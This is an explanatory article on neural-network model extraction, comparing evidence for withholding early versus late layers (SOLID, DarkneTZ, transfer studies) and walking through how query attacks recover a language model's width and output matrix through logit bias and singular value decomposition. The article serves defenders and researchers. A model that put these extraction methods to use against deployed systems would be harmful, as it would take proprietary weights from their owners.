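# Which Layers of a Neural Network Matter Most for Copying Its Function

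## What it means to copy a model from some of its layers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which a developer sets by training the network on examples. Training a large network takes a lot of money, data and skill, so owners often keep the weights secret. Model extraction, or model stealing, is the attempt to build a working copy without access to all the weights. Most research assumes the attacker can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. A smaller body of work assumes the attacker already has some of the network's layers and wants to rebuild the rest. Companies that want to release most of a model but keep a small part secret need to know how well this rebuilding works. Published studies disagree on whether they should keep back layers near the input or near the output.

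An attacker tries to copy a target model, which many authors call the "victim". The copy is the replica, also called a "surrogate" or "student". The layers the attacker has are the exposed layers, and the rest are the withheld layers. Functional replication means building a replica that behaves like the target, whether or not their weights match.

### A network as a chain of layers

The plainest definition comes from Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. A network is a chain of functions,

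f = fₖ₊₁ ∘ σ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ f₂ ∘ σ ∘ f₁,

which one reads from right to left. Each fⱼ is a layer. It multiplies the incoming list of numbers x by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, the biases: fⱼ(x) = Aⱼx + bⱼ. Between layers sits σ, a fixed non-linear function of each number separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The numbers that come out are the layer's features, and the unit that computes one of them is a neuron. Only the first layer receives the input itself. Every later layer works on the features from the layer before.

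Large language models are transformers, which have the same chain structure but more complex steps. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, write the feed-forward part as a small two-layer network, g(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. A residual connection adds the input back to give x + g(x), so the block adjusts the vector instead of replacing it.

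After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector into logits, the scores for each possible output before they become probabilities. A language model has one logit for each token in its vocabulary, and an image classifier has one for each class. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes language models in which the vector is much shorter than the list of logits. In the LLaMA family, for example, the vector has 4,096 to 8,192 numbers and the list has 32,000.

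Papers call layers near the input "early", "bottom" or "shallow", and layers near the output "late", "top" or "deep". There is no agreed boundary between the two groups. One scheme withholds only the final layer and another withholds the first four, and both count as tests of the general idea.

### Four grades of success

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues ranked attackers' aims by difficulty. The easiest is task accuracy, which means the replica gives the right answer about as often as the target. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the replica and target give the same output, right or wrong, so a replica with perfect fidelity repeats the target's mistakes. Functional equivalence requires the same output on every possible input. The strictest aim is to recover the target's weights.

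The strictest aim, recovering the exact weights, is impossible for anyone who sees only inputs and outputs, because many sets of weights compute the same function. If you double the bias and all the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halve the weights coming out of it, the network's function stays the same. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves it unchanged. Researchers therefore count weights as recovered when they match the originals except for such reorderings and rescalings.

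Functional equivalence can be hard to achieve and to check. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks that output zero except on a minute fraction of inputs, and an attacker who can only query such a network could need exponentially many queries to find those inputs. Checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, which means that no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore usually allow some error. Carlini and colleagues call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the set. Their attack copied a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 weights to within a worst-case error of 2⁻²⁵.

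Learning from the target's outputs, known as distillation, seldom gets that far. Jagielski and colleagues trained replicas on a target's answers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and the replicas agreed with the target on about 93.4% of test images. Giving a replica the target's starting weights and order of training examples raised this only to 93.7%. The remaining disagreement came from randomness in the graphics processor's arithmetic. On uniformly random inputs, agreement was 60.2% when neither the weights nor the order was matched. The 93.7% limit is specific to that task and training method, but it shows that a replica can perform about as well as the target and still be a different function.

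Recovering more of a model's weights also doesn't guarantee a replica that behaves more like it. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the direction of each neuron's incoming weights, meaning the weights up to an unknown multiplier. On a small network for artificial data, they recovered 139 of 256 directions, and the replica agreed with the target on 100% of the evaluation inputs. On a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they recovered 807 of 832 directions, but agreement was only 58.29%. The unknown multiplier can be negative, and the procedure got the sign right only about half the time on both networks. The artificial task was easy enough for the replica to reach full agreement despite the sign errors (plain distillation also reached 100% there), but CIFAR-10 was not.

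An attacker who wants a useful copy can therefore skip much of the work of exact recovery. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, 2026) simulated recovering a network's weights from a chip's power consumption. For an eight-layer image network, 5,000 recordings produced a replica that matched the target's 84.45% accuracy, whereas exact recovery of even simple networks can take more than 150,000 recordings.

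Studies of exposed and withheld layers mostly report the easiest grade of copying, which is how well the replica performs the task. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides the replica's benchmark score by the target's. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) mainly reports the replica's accuracy, but it also measured fidelity and found the same pattern.

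### Worth stealing and costly to lack

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The theft question is which layer would most help an attacker who starts with nothing. The withholding question is which missing layer would be hardest to replace for an attacker who has everything else. An experiment on one question does not necessarily answer the other.

We can see why in a toy two-layer network. Its logits are z = A₂h(x) + b₂, where h(x) = ReLU(A₁x + b₁) are the first layer's features.

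An attacker who has the first layer can compute the true features of any input. The unknown A₂ and b₂ enter the formula linearly, so given logits for enough varied inputs, the attacker can solve for them by least squares, the method that fits a straight line to points. Jagielski and colleagues finish their attack on two-layer networks this way. If the target returns only labels, the attacker fits a linear classifier to the known features, which is still routine.

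Now suppose the attacker has only the second layer. The missing weights come before the ReLU, so the problem is no longer linear. The replacement first layer must also supply features in exactly the order and scale that fit the second layer's weights. Suppose the second layer computes a score by subtracting the second feature from the first, and a positive score means "cat". An input with features 5 and 2 scores 3. An attacker might train a new first layer that finds the same two features in the opposite order. This would be harmless in a network trained from scratch, since the second layer would adapt. With the second layer fixed, the score is −3 and the replica no longer classifies the input as a cat. If the order is right but the second feature comes out four times too large, the score is also −3.

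An attacker can reduce this difficulty in two ways. The first is to let the exposed second layer change during training, which loses some of the benefit of having it. The second is to work backwards from the logits to the features and fit the first layer to those. This requires the columns of A₂ to be linearly independent, which is possible only if there are at least as many logits as features. It doesn't work for a classifier with ten classes and hundreds of features, because infinitely many sets of features produce the same ten logits. A language model's final matrix usually has the right shape, but it comes after dozens of blocks rather than one layer.

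Experiments on real networks fit the easy half of the toy example. Biswas and colleagues recovered what they could of the earlier layers. With the output layer left random, one replica agreed with its target on 14.34% of inputs, and fitting that layer raised agreement to 100%. The task was again artificial, and the attack had help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have, including access to the target's true weights. Hasan and Vassilev recovered the first-layer directions inside a feed-forward part of an image transformer, kept them fixed, and fitted the part's other parameters. When they put this substitute into the classifier, it agreed with the original on more than 92% of images. However, their attacker could query the feed-forward part directly, and the rest of the classifier was the original.

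In a two-layer network, stealing one layer is the same as missing the other, so the layer that is more useful to steal is also the harder one to do without. The toy network shows that having only the first layer and having only the second are not equally hard cases. With three layers, the two rankings can differ, because a layer can be nearly useless on its own and still be hard to replace. An attacker who steals only the middle layer gains little, knowing neither the features that go into it nor the weights applied to its output. But an attacker who is missing only the middle layer must still produce features in the order and scale that fit the third.

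### How parts of a model get out

Sometimes a model's owner releases some of its layers on purpose. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor whose contents the device's owner cannot read. Running a whole network inside one can make it up to 50 times slower, as Zhang and colleagues note, so designers put a few layers inside and leave the others on an ordinary graphics processor. Huang and colleagues propose the same kind of split for language models in a semi-open deployment, where the customer receives most of the weights and can fine-tune them (train them further on private data) while a few layers stay protected. *SLIP* (2024) instead divides individual weight matrices between two parties, and states that this does not stop anyone from copying the model through queries.

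Queries to a public interface can reveal some of a model's layers. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars, up to an unknown linear transformation. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces, but *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) describes how rounding errors still reveal some information about the output layer when users can add their own bias to the logits. Other query attacks recover layers one at a time, starting from the input, but they work on small ReLU networks with very precise outputs, conditions that production language models do not meet.

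The remaining route is physical access or a leak from memory. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, list power analysis, the timing of shared memory caches, and plain copying of the model file from a phone. Power analysis recovers layers in order from the input, and each layer is harder than the one before. When Qaiss and colleagues simulated this on an eleven-layer network without measurement noise, 500 recordings were enough for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The layers an attacker gets therefore depend largely on the route. Power analysis yields early layers, a language model's interface yields the last one, and a deliberate split yields whichever layers the designer chose.

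### The common attack

From there, the attacks are similar. The attacker builds a network with the target's architecture, copies the exposed layers into it, fills the remaining layers with other weights, and trains the network on the target's outputs.

Huang and colleagues fill the gap left by the protected layers with random weights, then train either the whole replica or only the replacement layers, leaving the exposed ones fixed. Another variant trains the replacement directly on the protected part's output vectors. Qaiss and colleagues also keep the early layers they recovered and reinitialize the others. Zhang and colleagues start from a public base model, either the one from which the target was fine-tuned or a close relative of it, and overwrite its weights with the exposed ones wherever they have them, so the gap already contains trained layers. Much of the disagreement about early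 and late layers comes from this difference in how the gap is filled.

Attackers also differ in what else they have:

- Queries. The target may return a bare label, a few probabilities or all the logits. Zhang and colleagues allow only labels, and fewer queries than 1% of the size of the training set. Huang and colleagues allow full outputs, and train on 51,000 examples in the basic attack and up to 500,000 in stronger ones.
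- Data. Even unlabelled examples can stand in for queries. With 250 queries on CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues got a replica with 53.35% accuracy by ordinary training, and 87.98% by a method that also learned from the unlabelled images.
- The architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers. Both Huang and Zhang assume that the attacker knows it or can work it out from the exposed part.
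- A public base model. Many targets began as one, and an attacker who can identify it has plausible weights for every withheld layer before sending a single query.

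## The case for withholding the early layers

Most of the evidence for withholding early layers comes from a single line of work. The first version, EX-Priv, appeared in 2024 in *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-box Extractions*. Its main finding was that withholding one layer of Llama2-7B protects the model about as well as withholding all 32. An intermediate version was called SCARA, and Huang and colleagues presented the final one, SOLID, at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025. Some terms changed (SCARA's "recovery ratio" became SOLID's "distillation ratio"), but the theorem and the conclusion carried over, so the three papers amount to one study and don't confirm each other.

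In *Position*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the experiments to argue that vendors could offer a kind of semi-open deployment, in which banks, hospitals and government agencies run closed models on their own machines, provided that a few early layers stay in protected hardware. Earlier schemes protected layers at the end of the network instead. DarkneTZ, for example, protects only the last layer.

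### Measuring what the attacker gets

Huang and colleagues measure an attack by its distillation ratio. Let I be the set of withheld layers, D the attacker's training examples, θ the target's weights and θ_dist(I, D) the replica's weights. If s scores an output against the correct answer Y, the ratio is

R(I) = E[s(f(X; θ_dist(I, D)), Y)] / E[s(f(X; θ), Y)].

The ratio R(I) is the replica's average test score divided by the target's, so a replica that scores 45 where the target scores 60 has a ratio of 75%. The replica's score is also averaged over the attacker's choice of examples and random starting weights. The experiments approximate this average with three random seeds for the smaller models and one for the largest. R([L]) is the ratio when the owner withholds every layer, and the question is how small the withheld set I can be while R(I) stays close to R([L]).

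The ratio compares the replica with the correct answers, so it can go above 100%. One replica of Llama2-7B reached 110% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects. This may be because half of the attacker's examples came from MMLU's auxiliary training set.

All three attacks start by replacing the withheld layers with randomly initialized ones. FT-all then trains the whole replica, FT-closed trains only the replacement layers, and SEM trains the replacement layers to reproduce the withheld layers' output vectors. SEM is realistic when the early layers are withheld, because the exposed layers run on the customer's hardware and take those vectors as input.

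Half of the examples for the basic attack come from MMLU and half from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. The larger sets add medical and programming conversations, maths problems and more general instructions. The five targets range from Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, to Llama2-70B, with 70 billion. Huang and colleagues test each replica on sixteen benchmarks covering reasoning, reading, factual knowledge, code, maths and general ability, and average the ratios. The averages for four of the models under FT-all are given below, with brackets showing the share of each model's parameters that was withheld.

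| Target | A few early layers withheld | Only the last layer withheld | Everything withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 21.9% (2.50%) | 77.9% (1.25%) | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 25.3% (3.16%) | 86.5% (3.16%) | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% (3.16%) | 73.7% (3.16%) | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 23.9% (6.25%) | 88.9% (3.16%) | 22.4% |

The comparison for Llama2-70B and Phi-2 is a little unfair, because it withholds two early layers but only one late layer. But the result hardly changes when the numbers are equal. Withholding the first two of Llama2-70B's 80 layers gave 21.7%, and withholding the last two gave 74.9%. Results on this model were also similar under the other attacks. FT-closed and SEM gave 22.6% and 22.4% with the early layers withheld, and 78.1% and 77.4% with the last layer withheld.

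More data barely helped an attacker who lacked the first layer. On Llama2-7B, increasing the data from 51,000 examples to 500,000 raised the ratio from 25.1% to 25.5%.

### What a ratio of 22% means

A ratio of 22% sounds as if the attacker got about a fifth of the model. In fact the attacker got nothing.

Many of the benchmarks are multiple choice, so a replica that guesses still gets some answers right. On a two-choice test, guessing scores 50%. If the target scores 80%, the guesser's distillation ratio is 50/80, or 62.5%. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama2-70B scores 80.7% and the replica missing two early layers scores 50.5%, a ratio of 62.6%. With everything withheld, the ratio is 63.0%.

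The raw scores for Llama2-70B show the same thing on other tests.

| Test | Guessing | Target | First two layers withheld | Everything withheld | Last two layers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 80.7 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 79.1 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 74.7 | 51.2 | 51.1 | 72.9 |
| ARC-easy | 25 | 80.4 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 76.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 82.2 | 25.8 | 26.7 | 79.5 |
| MMLU | 25 | 63.1 | 23.2 | 23.0 | 63.6 |
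| TriviaQA (written answer) | 0 | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.7 |
| GSM8K maths (written answer) | 0 | 53.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 |

Three replicas from a comparison scheme that exposes only the first six layers did worse than random guessing on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. All three scored exactly 37.83%, which is the share of questions whose answer is "no", so they presumably answered "no" to every question.

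A model that guesses at random on every multiple-choice test and scores zero wherever it has to write an answer would have an average ratio of 23.0% against Llama2-70B across the whole suite. The replica missing two early layers got 21.7% and the one missing all 80 layers got 22.6%, so both did slightly worse than this baseline.

In these tests, withholding a few early layers protected the model as well as withholding all of it, but this result means less than it seems to. When the whole model is withheld, the attacker has to train a language model with up to 70 billion weights from random values on 51,000 examples, which no one would expect to work. Both replicas scored at the floor, so the scores don't show which would have been easier to improve. One layer of Llama2-7B has about 200 million weights and the whole model has nearly seven billion, so replacing one layer would probably take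 less effort. A real attacker would also be more likely to start from a public base model than from random weights.

The difference between early and late layers remains after correcting for guessing, which had made it look smaller than it was. On tests with written answers, where guessing scores nothing, replicas missing the last two layers kept a good part of the target's ability, while replicas missing the first two had none. If we rescale the average so that guessing counts as 0 and the target as 100, withholding the last two layers of Llama2-70B leaves a score of about 67, and withholding the first two leaves about 0.

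Huang and colleagues don't discuss chance-level scores. Their test with more data comes closest to an answer, because nearly ten times as many examples should have helped a bit if the first layer were only slow to relearn. MMLU scores rose slightly, from 24.3% to 26.4%, while maths and code stayed at zero. This is decent evidence that attacks somewhat bigger than the basic one also fail, but little evidence about a much bigger one. The 500,000 examples, at no more than 512 tokens each, total at most 256 million tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion.

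### How hard the attacker tried

The basic FT-all attack may have been too short. Its learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, started at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and then fell. Meta used that rate to fine-tune Llama 2, but used one about fifteen times higher to train the 7B model from scratch. Five passes over 51,000 examples in batches of 128 make about 2,000 updates. Even if every update pushed a weight in the same direction, the weight would move by only about 0.02. Random weights in a layer of this width typically start out at 0.01 to 0.02, so much of the original randomness would remain.

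The same short training brought Llama2-7B to 86.5% when the missing layer was the last one. This shows that a random last layer does much less damage than a random first layer, but not that the first layer can't be repaired.

The larger runs partly answer this objection. If they also used five passes, 500,000 examples gave the attacker nearly ten times as many updates, and the replica still did no better than guessing. SEM went further, with an initial learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 30 passes in batches of 32, or about 48,000 updates. It also failed, with ratios between 22.0% and 25.0% on all five models.

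The failure of SEM is the hardest evidence to explain away, and also the strangest. The attacker knows the input and output of the missing layer, and has up to 26 million pairs of them, each with thousands of numbers. Fitting one layer to that much data looks like an ordinary regression problem. Hasan and Vassilev had similar access to the feed-forward part of an image transformer, and their substitute worked well in the full classifier. SEM may fail because a small average error can still be large in the few directions that later layers depend on. In that case, an attacker could first fit a replacement to the missing layer's outputs, then train the whole replica to correct the remaining error. Huang and colleagues report each attack separately, so combining them is an obvious thing to try.

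### The transition-layer theorem

The theoretical argument is that later layers magnify an early mistake. Huang and colleagues try to prove this for a simplified transformer in which each layer is

φᵢ(X) = X + softmax(XQᵢ(XKᵢ)ᵀ / (√d_Q ‖X‖²)) X.

X is a matrix with one row per token. The query matrix Qᵢ and the key matrix Kᵢ determine how much each token draws on every other token. Each has d_Q columns. The softmax function turns these amounts into positive weights that add up to one. Each layer therefore adds a weighted average of all the tokens to every token.

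The theorem applies when the weights of one layer, a fraction α of the way from input to output, are replaced and the number of layers goes to infinity. By the theorem, there is a threshold α* between 0 and 1. If the replaced layer comes before the threshold, the output matrix almost surely has rank one for every input, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. If the replaced layer comes after it, there is at least one target whose output keeps a higher rank on some input, whatever the replacement weights are. Huang and colleagues call the layer at the threshold the transition layer.

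The proof splits each column of X into its average over the tokens and the tokens' deviations from that average. Mixing the tokens makes them more alike, so one layer multiplies the deviations by at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1 and depends on how large the query and key matrices can be. The same layer multiplies the average by 2, because it adds the average to each token's existing vector.

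Suppose the columns average zero to begin with. A wrong layer will almost certainly introduce some average, and every layer after it doubles that amount. If the mistake comes early, there are many doublings left and the average swamps the deviations, so that all tokens end up with the same vector. The output then no longer distinguishes one word from another. If the mistake comes late, there are too few doublings left. Comparing the two growth rates gives

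α* = log₂(2 / (1 + β)).

With β = 0.5, for instance, the threshold lies about 41% of the way through the network.

The simplified network is infinitely deep and has no feed-forward parts. In a real layer, those parts hold most of the weights, and because they process each token separately, they can push tokens apart again. Only one layer is missing from the simplified network, and the attacker leaves the others unchanged, which rules out FT-all. The doubling is exact only if the attention weights add up to one over the receiving tokens as well as over the tokens being drawn on, and softmax guarantees only the second.

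A more basic problem is that the unaltered target also shows the collapse that the theorem treats as the sign of a failed copy. Every layer of the target doubles the average and multiplies the deviations by at most 1 + β. With β = 0.5 and 80 layers, the deviations shrink by a factor of about ten billion relative to the average. By the proof's own steps, the target's output collapses to rank one on any input whose columns don't average exactly zero, which is almost every input.

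The quality of the copy makes no difference either, because the first half of the theorem covers replacement weights drawn from any continuous distribution, including weights within a billionth of the correct ones. The second half also contains a slip. Its example is an input whose columns are all identical, and they stay identical to the end because each layer treats every column the same way. The output therefore has rank one in this case too, and the proof shows only that the tokens don't all end up with the same vector.

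The experiments don't fit the theorem well. Query and key matrices are the only weights in the simplified network, so withholding them in the first layer should be enough to ruin the replica. When Huang and colleagues did this with the real Llama2-7B, the replica still got 85.6% of the target's average score, compared with 31.4% when they withheld everything. (These figures are ratios of average scores, which makes the floor a little higher than in the earlier comparison.) The replicas of Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5 got between 65% and 70%. The first layer must therefore be hard to replace mainly because of its other weights, which the theorem leaves out.

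Errors might still grow as they pass through a real network. In the SCARA version, Huang and colleagues made small changes to the first layer of Llama2-7B and found that the vectors at later layers deviated steadily more with depth. This fits their explanation, but they measured the absolute size of the deviation. The vectors themselves can grow as each layer adds to them (in the simplified network, their average doubles at each layer), so the deviation might be growing only in proportion to the vectors. Dividing the deviation by the length of the vector would show whether it also grows relative to the vector.

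### The distillation difficulty score

Running a full attack for every possible set of layers would be expensive, so SOLID picks the layers with a shortcut that needs no training. Huang and colleagues call it distillation difficulty, DD(I), and define it as the replica's expected loss before the attacker starts to train. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the first layer as the candidate set.
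2. Replace its weights with random ones and leave the rest of the network as it is.
3. Run the network on 1,500 examples from MMLU and Alpaca and measure the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Average the result over three random draws.
4. Do the same with random weights in every layer, to get the full score.
5. Stop if the candidate's score is at least 95% of the full score. Otherwise add the next layer and repeat.

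On Llama2-7B the full score is 11.19, so a candidate must score at least 10.63. The first layer alone scores 11.11, so the search stops there. A model that gave each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 10.4, so a network with a random first layer does slightly worse than uniform guessing. Putting random weights in the second-to-last layer gives a score of only 3.06, so an attacker with a random late layer starts from a network that mostly works.

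Huang and colleagues justify the shortcut with a Taylor expansion, in which the loss after training equals the loss before training plus a term that depends on how far the weights have moved. They argue that in very large networks, a modest number of examples moves the weights very little. But assuming that training hardly changes the replica amounts to assuming that the attack fails. The approximation suits the short FT-all attack quite well, because its low learning rate kept the weights close to where they started, but it may not hold for an attacker who trains for longer.

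In these experiments, the score predicts the distillation ratio well across layers, with a correlation of −0.98 for Llama2-7B and between −0.92 and −0.95 for the other models. The relation is looser within a single layer. On Phi-2, randomising the query and key matrices in the first layer gives a score of 6.65, while randomising all four attention matrices gives only 2.00, yet the replicas end up close together at 65% and 60%. The score failed outright on OPT-350M, a much smaller model whose middle layers were the hardest to replace, and Huang and colleagues concluded that their method doesn't suit small models.

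The published numbers for Phi-2 don't match the 95% stopping rule, either. The full score is 11.32, so a candidate set needs about 10.75. The first two layers, which SOLID withholds, score 10.07, and the first ten score 10.14. As written, the rule would have withheld far more of the model than Huang and colleagues did. The mismatch did no harm in practice, because the replica missing two layers was already close to guessing.

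The score also depends on what replaces the withheld layers. The value of 11.11 for the first layer of Llama2-7B measures the damage from replacing that layer with random weights. An attacker who instead used the first layer of a closely related public model might start from a much lower loss. The procedure would then have to withhold more layers, or different ones, to reach the same threshold.

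## The case for withholding the late layers

SOLID's attackers replace the withheld layers with random weights. Someone copying a fine-tuned model may instead be able to take usable early layers from a free public model. The argument for withholding the late layers builds on this possibility. On this view, early layers do much the same job in many networks, while late layers hold what the owner added by fine-tuning. An attacker who gets only the early layers would still have to learn what makes the model valuable.

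### General and specific features

The evidence for this goes back to image recognition. Networks trained on photographs nearly always learn to detect edges and blobs of colour in their first layer. The last layer must differ between tasks, since each of its outputs stands for one class in one task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured where the layers change from general to task-specific in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*

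They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at random into two sets of 500, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first n layers of network A into a new network and froze them, so that training couldn't change them. They gave the other layers random starting weights and trained those layers on B. If the new network classified B's pictures as well as network B did, the first n layers of A were general, at least for B. As a control, they did the same with the first n layers of network B.

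Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dipped slightly at layer three and fell further from layer four onwards. With seven layers copied, it was down about 8 percentage points. In a second experiment, one task used man-made objects and the other used natural ones, and the drop grew to about 25 points. The late layers had specialised, especially when the tasks had less in common.

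The control supports the argument less well. It is almost the same as the attack that an owner who withholds late layers has to worry about, in which the attacker keeps the first n layers, puts random weights in the rest, and trains the network. When Yosinski and colleagues kept six or seven of the eight layers, the network regained nearly all its accuracy. They concluded that one or two layers at the end are simple enough to relearn. The network did worst when they kept four or five layers, apparently because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that the new layers couldn't rediscover. Keeping only one or two layers also worked well. An attacker would rarely have the 645,000 labelled images used here, so relearning six layers would normally be much harder. But withholding only the last layer looks like a poor choice.

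General features are also not necessarily easy to replace. In these experiments, the later layers were trained on top of the copied ones, so they could adapt to the order and scale of the features they received. An attacker who is missing the early layers has later layers that already depend on a particular order and scale. The transfer results show that good early features are easy to obtain, but not that they will fit a given target.

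### Private data and cheap protection

Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) gave a second reason for protecting the end of the network. Their system, *DarkneTZ*, runs networks on phones and other small devices. Their test board had 16 mebibytes of protected memory, too little for most networks, so they had to choose which layers to put there. They cited the 2014 transfer results and reasoned that the last layers hold the most information about the particular data used in training.

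They tested this with membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set, which matters if the records are medical, for example. The attacker could see the features and gradients of every exposed layer. On three networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 71.5% to 88.3% of the pictures the attacker identified as training data really were. With the last layer protected, this fell to about 51%, no better than guessing. Protecting the first layers instead made no significant difference.

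Protecting the last layer also took little extra processor time, about 3% per prediction, whereas protecting as many layers as would fit in the protected memory could multiply the time by ten.

The networks in this test leaked an unusual amount of information about their training pictures. One classified 97.0% of its training pictures correctly but only 43.9% of new ones, so it had memorised a great deal. On a second set of pictures, where the networks had memorised less, the attacker's precision was at most 56.7% even with every layer exposed, so the protection could make little difference.

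The bigger problem here is that membership inference is a different threat from functional replication. An attacker who can't tell whose photograph was in the training set may still be able to rebuild the classifier. The best layer to protect depends on what the defender wants to prevent. Mo and colleagues mention an earlier scheme for cloud servers that shielded the first layers because early features reveal the user's input. Their own result is a good reason to hide the last layer from someone looking for training data, but hiding only that layer has worked poorly against copying in later tests on both image classifiers and language models.

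### Solving for the output matrix

In a language model the very last layer has a particular weakness, which is that it is linear. Let h be the vector of d features that leaves the last block, and z the list of v logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Then

z = Wh,

where W is a matrix with v rows and d columns. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, and the features are the weights. In the smallest LLaMA model, the 32,000 logits can therefore vary in only 4,096 independent directions.

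Suppose an attacker sends n prompts and makes the resulting lists the columns of a matrix Q. If the columns of H are the matching features, then Q = WH. The rank of Q, which is the largest number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed d, and it will equal d if at least d of the prompts are sufficiently varied. The attacker can therefore find the model's width by collecting lists until new ones stop increasing the rank.

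A model with five tokens and a width of two shows how this works.

| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt 1, h = (3, 1) | Logit for prompt 2, h = (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 3, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The attacker sees only the logits. The logits for prompt 3 are the logits for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2, and any further prompt will also give some combination of those two sets, so the width is two.

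The attacker can also use the first two lists as the columns of a substitute for W. This substitute equals WG, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix with columns (3, 1) and (1, 2). For prompt 3, the target has the features (2, −1), but a replica with the substitute needs (1, −1) to produce the same logits.

An attacker can't determine G from the logits, because replacing W with WG and h with G⁻¹h leaves them unchanged, since (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh. Recovering W "up to an unknown invertible matrix" means recovering WG without knowing G. An attacker who is going to train the earlier layers anyway doesn't need to know G, since those layers can learn to produce the transformed features.

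Real logits contain rounding errors, which make every new list look slightly independent of the others. Singular value decomposition handles these errors by writing Q as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular and have length one, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. Each singular value measures how much Q varies in one direction. In the toy example they are about 9.5, 4.5 and 0. In a real model they drop sharply after the first d, and the first d columns of UΣ substitute for W.

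### From open models to OpenAI's

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open models, where they could check the answer. They found the width of the largest LLaMA model, 8,192, to within two. After they fitted the best G, the typical error in the recovered matrix was 0.00005, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix. On GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

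Commercial interfaces didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five most likely tokens, and it let users add a bias to the logits of tokens of their choice. This turns out to be enough. The attacker adds a large bias B to token i, which pushes it into the top five alongside a reference token R. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token, so this amount cancels when the attacker compares the two log-probabilities yᵢ and y_R:

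zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

One query handles four tokens, and repeating it across the vocabulary gives every logit relative to R. These differences are also linear in h, so the rest of the attack works as before.

OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models. The figures below are upper limits on the cost in dollars.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
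|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right, and asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated that such an attack would cost under 1,000 dollars. They collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Widths are usually powers of two, so they made the plausible guess that the true width was 4,096 and that about 500 corrupted outputs had inflated the count.

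They also showed that once the attacker has d independent lists, d logits from a new prompt normally determine all the others, so each later prompt takes fewer queries. In the toy model, the logit of token 4 is always twice that of token 1 minus that of token 2, so the attacker can calculate it instead of querying it.

Finlayson and colleagues thought that removing the bias setting would close this leak but make the product less useful, because customers also use the setting for legitimate purposes such as blocking unwanted words. OpenAI seems to have settled at first for slowing the attack. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that still offered a bias and the log-probability of the top token. An attacker could find any other token's log-probability by searching for the smallest bias that made the model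 choose it.

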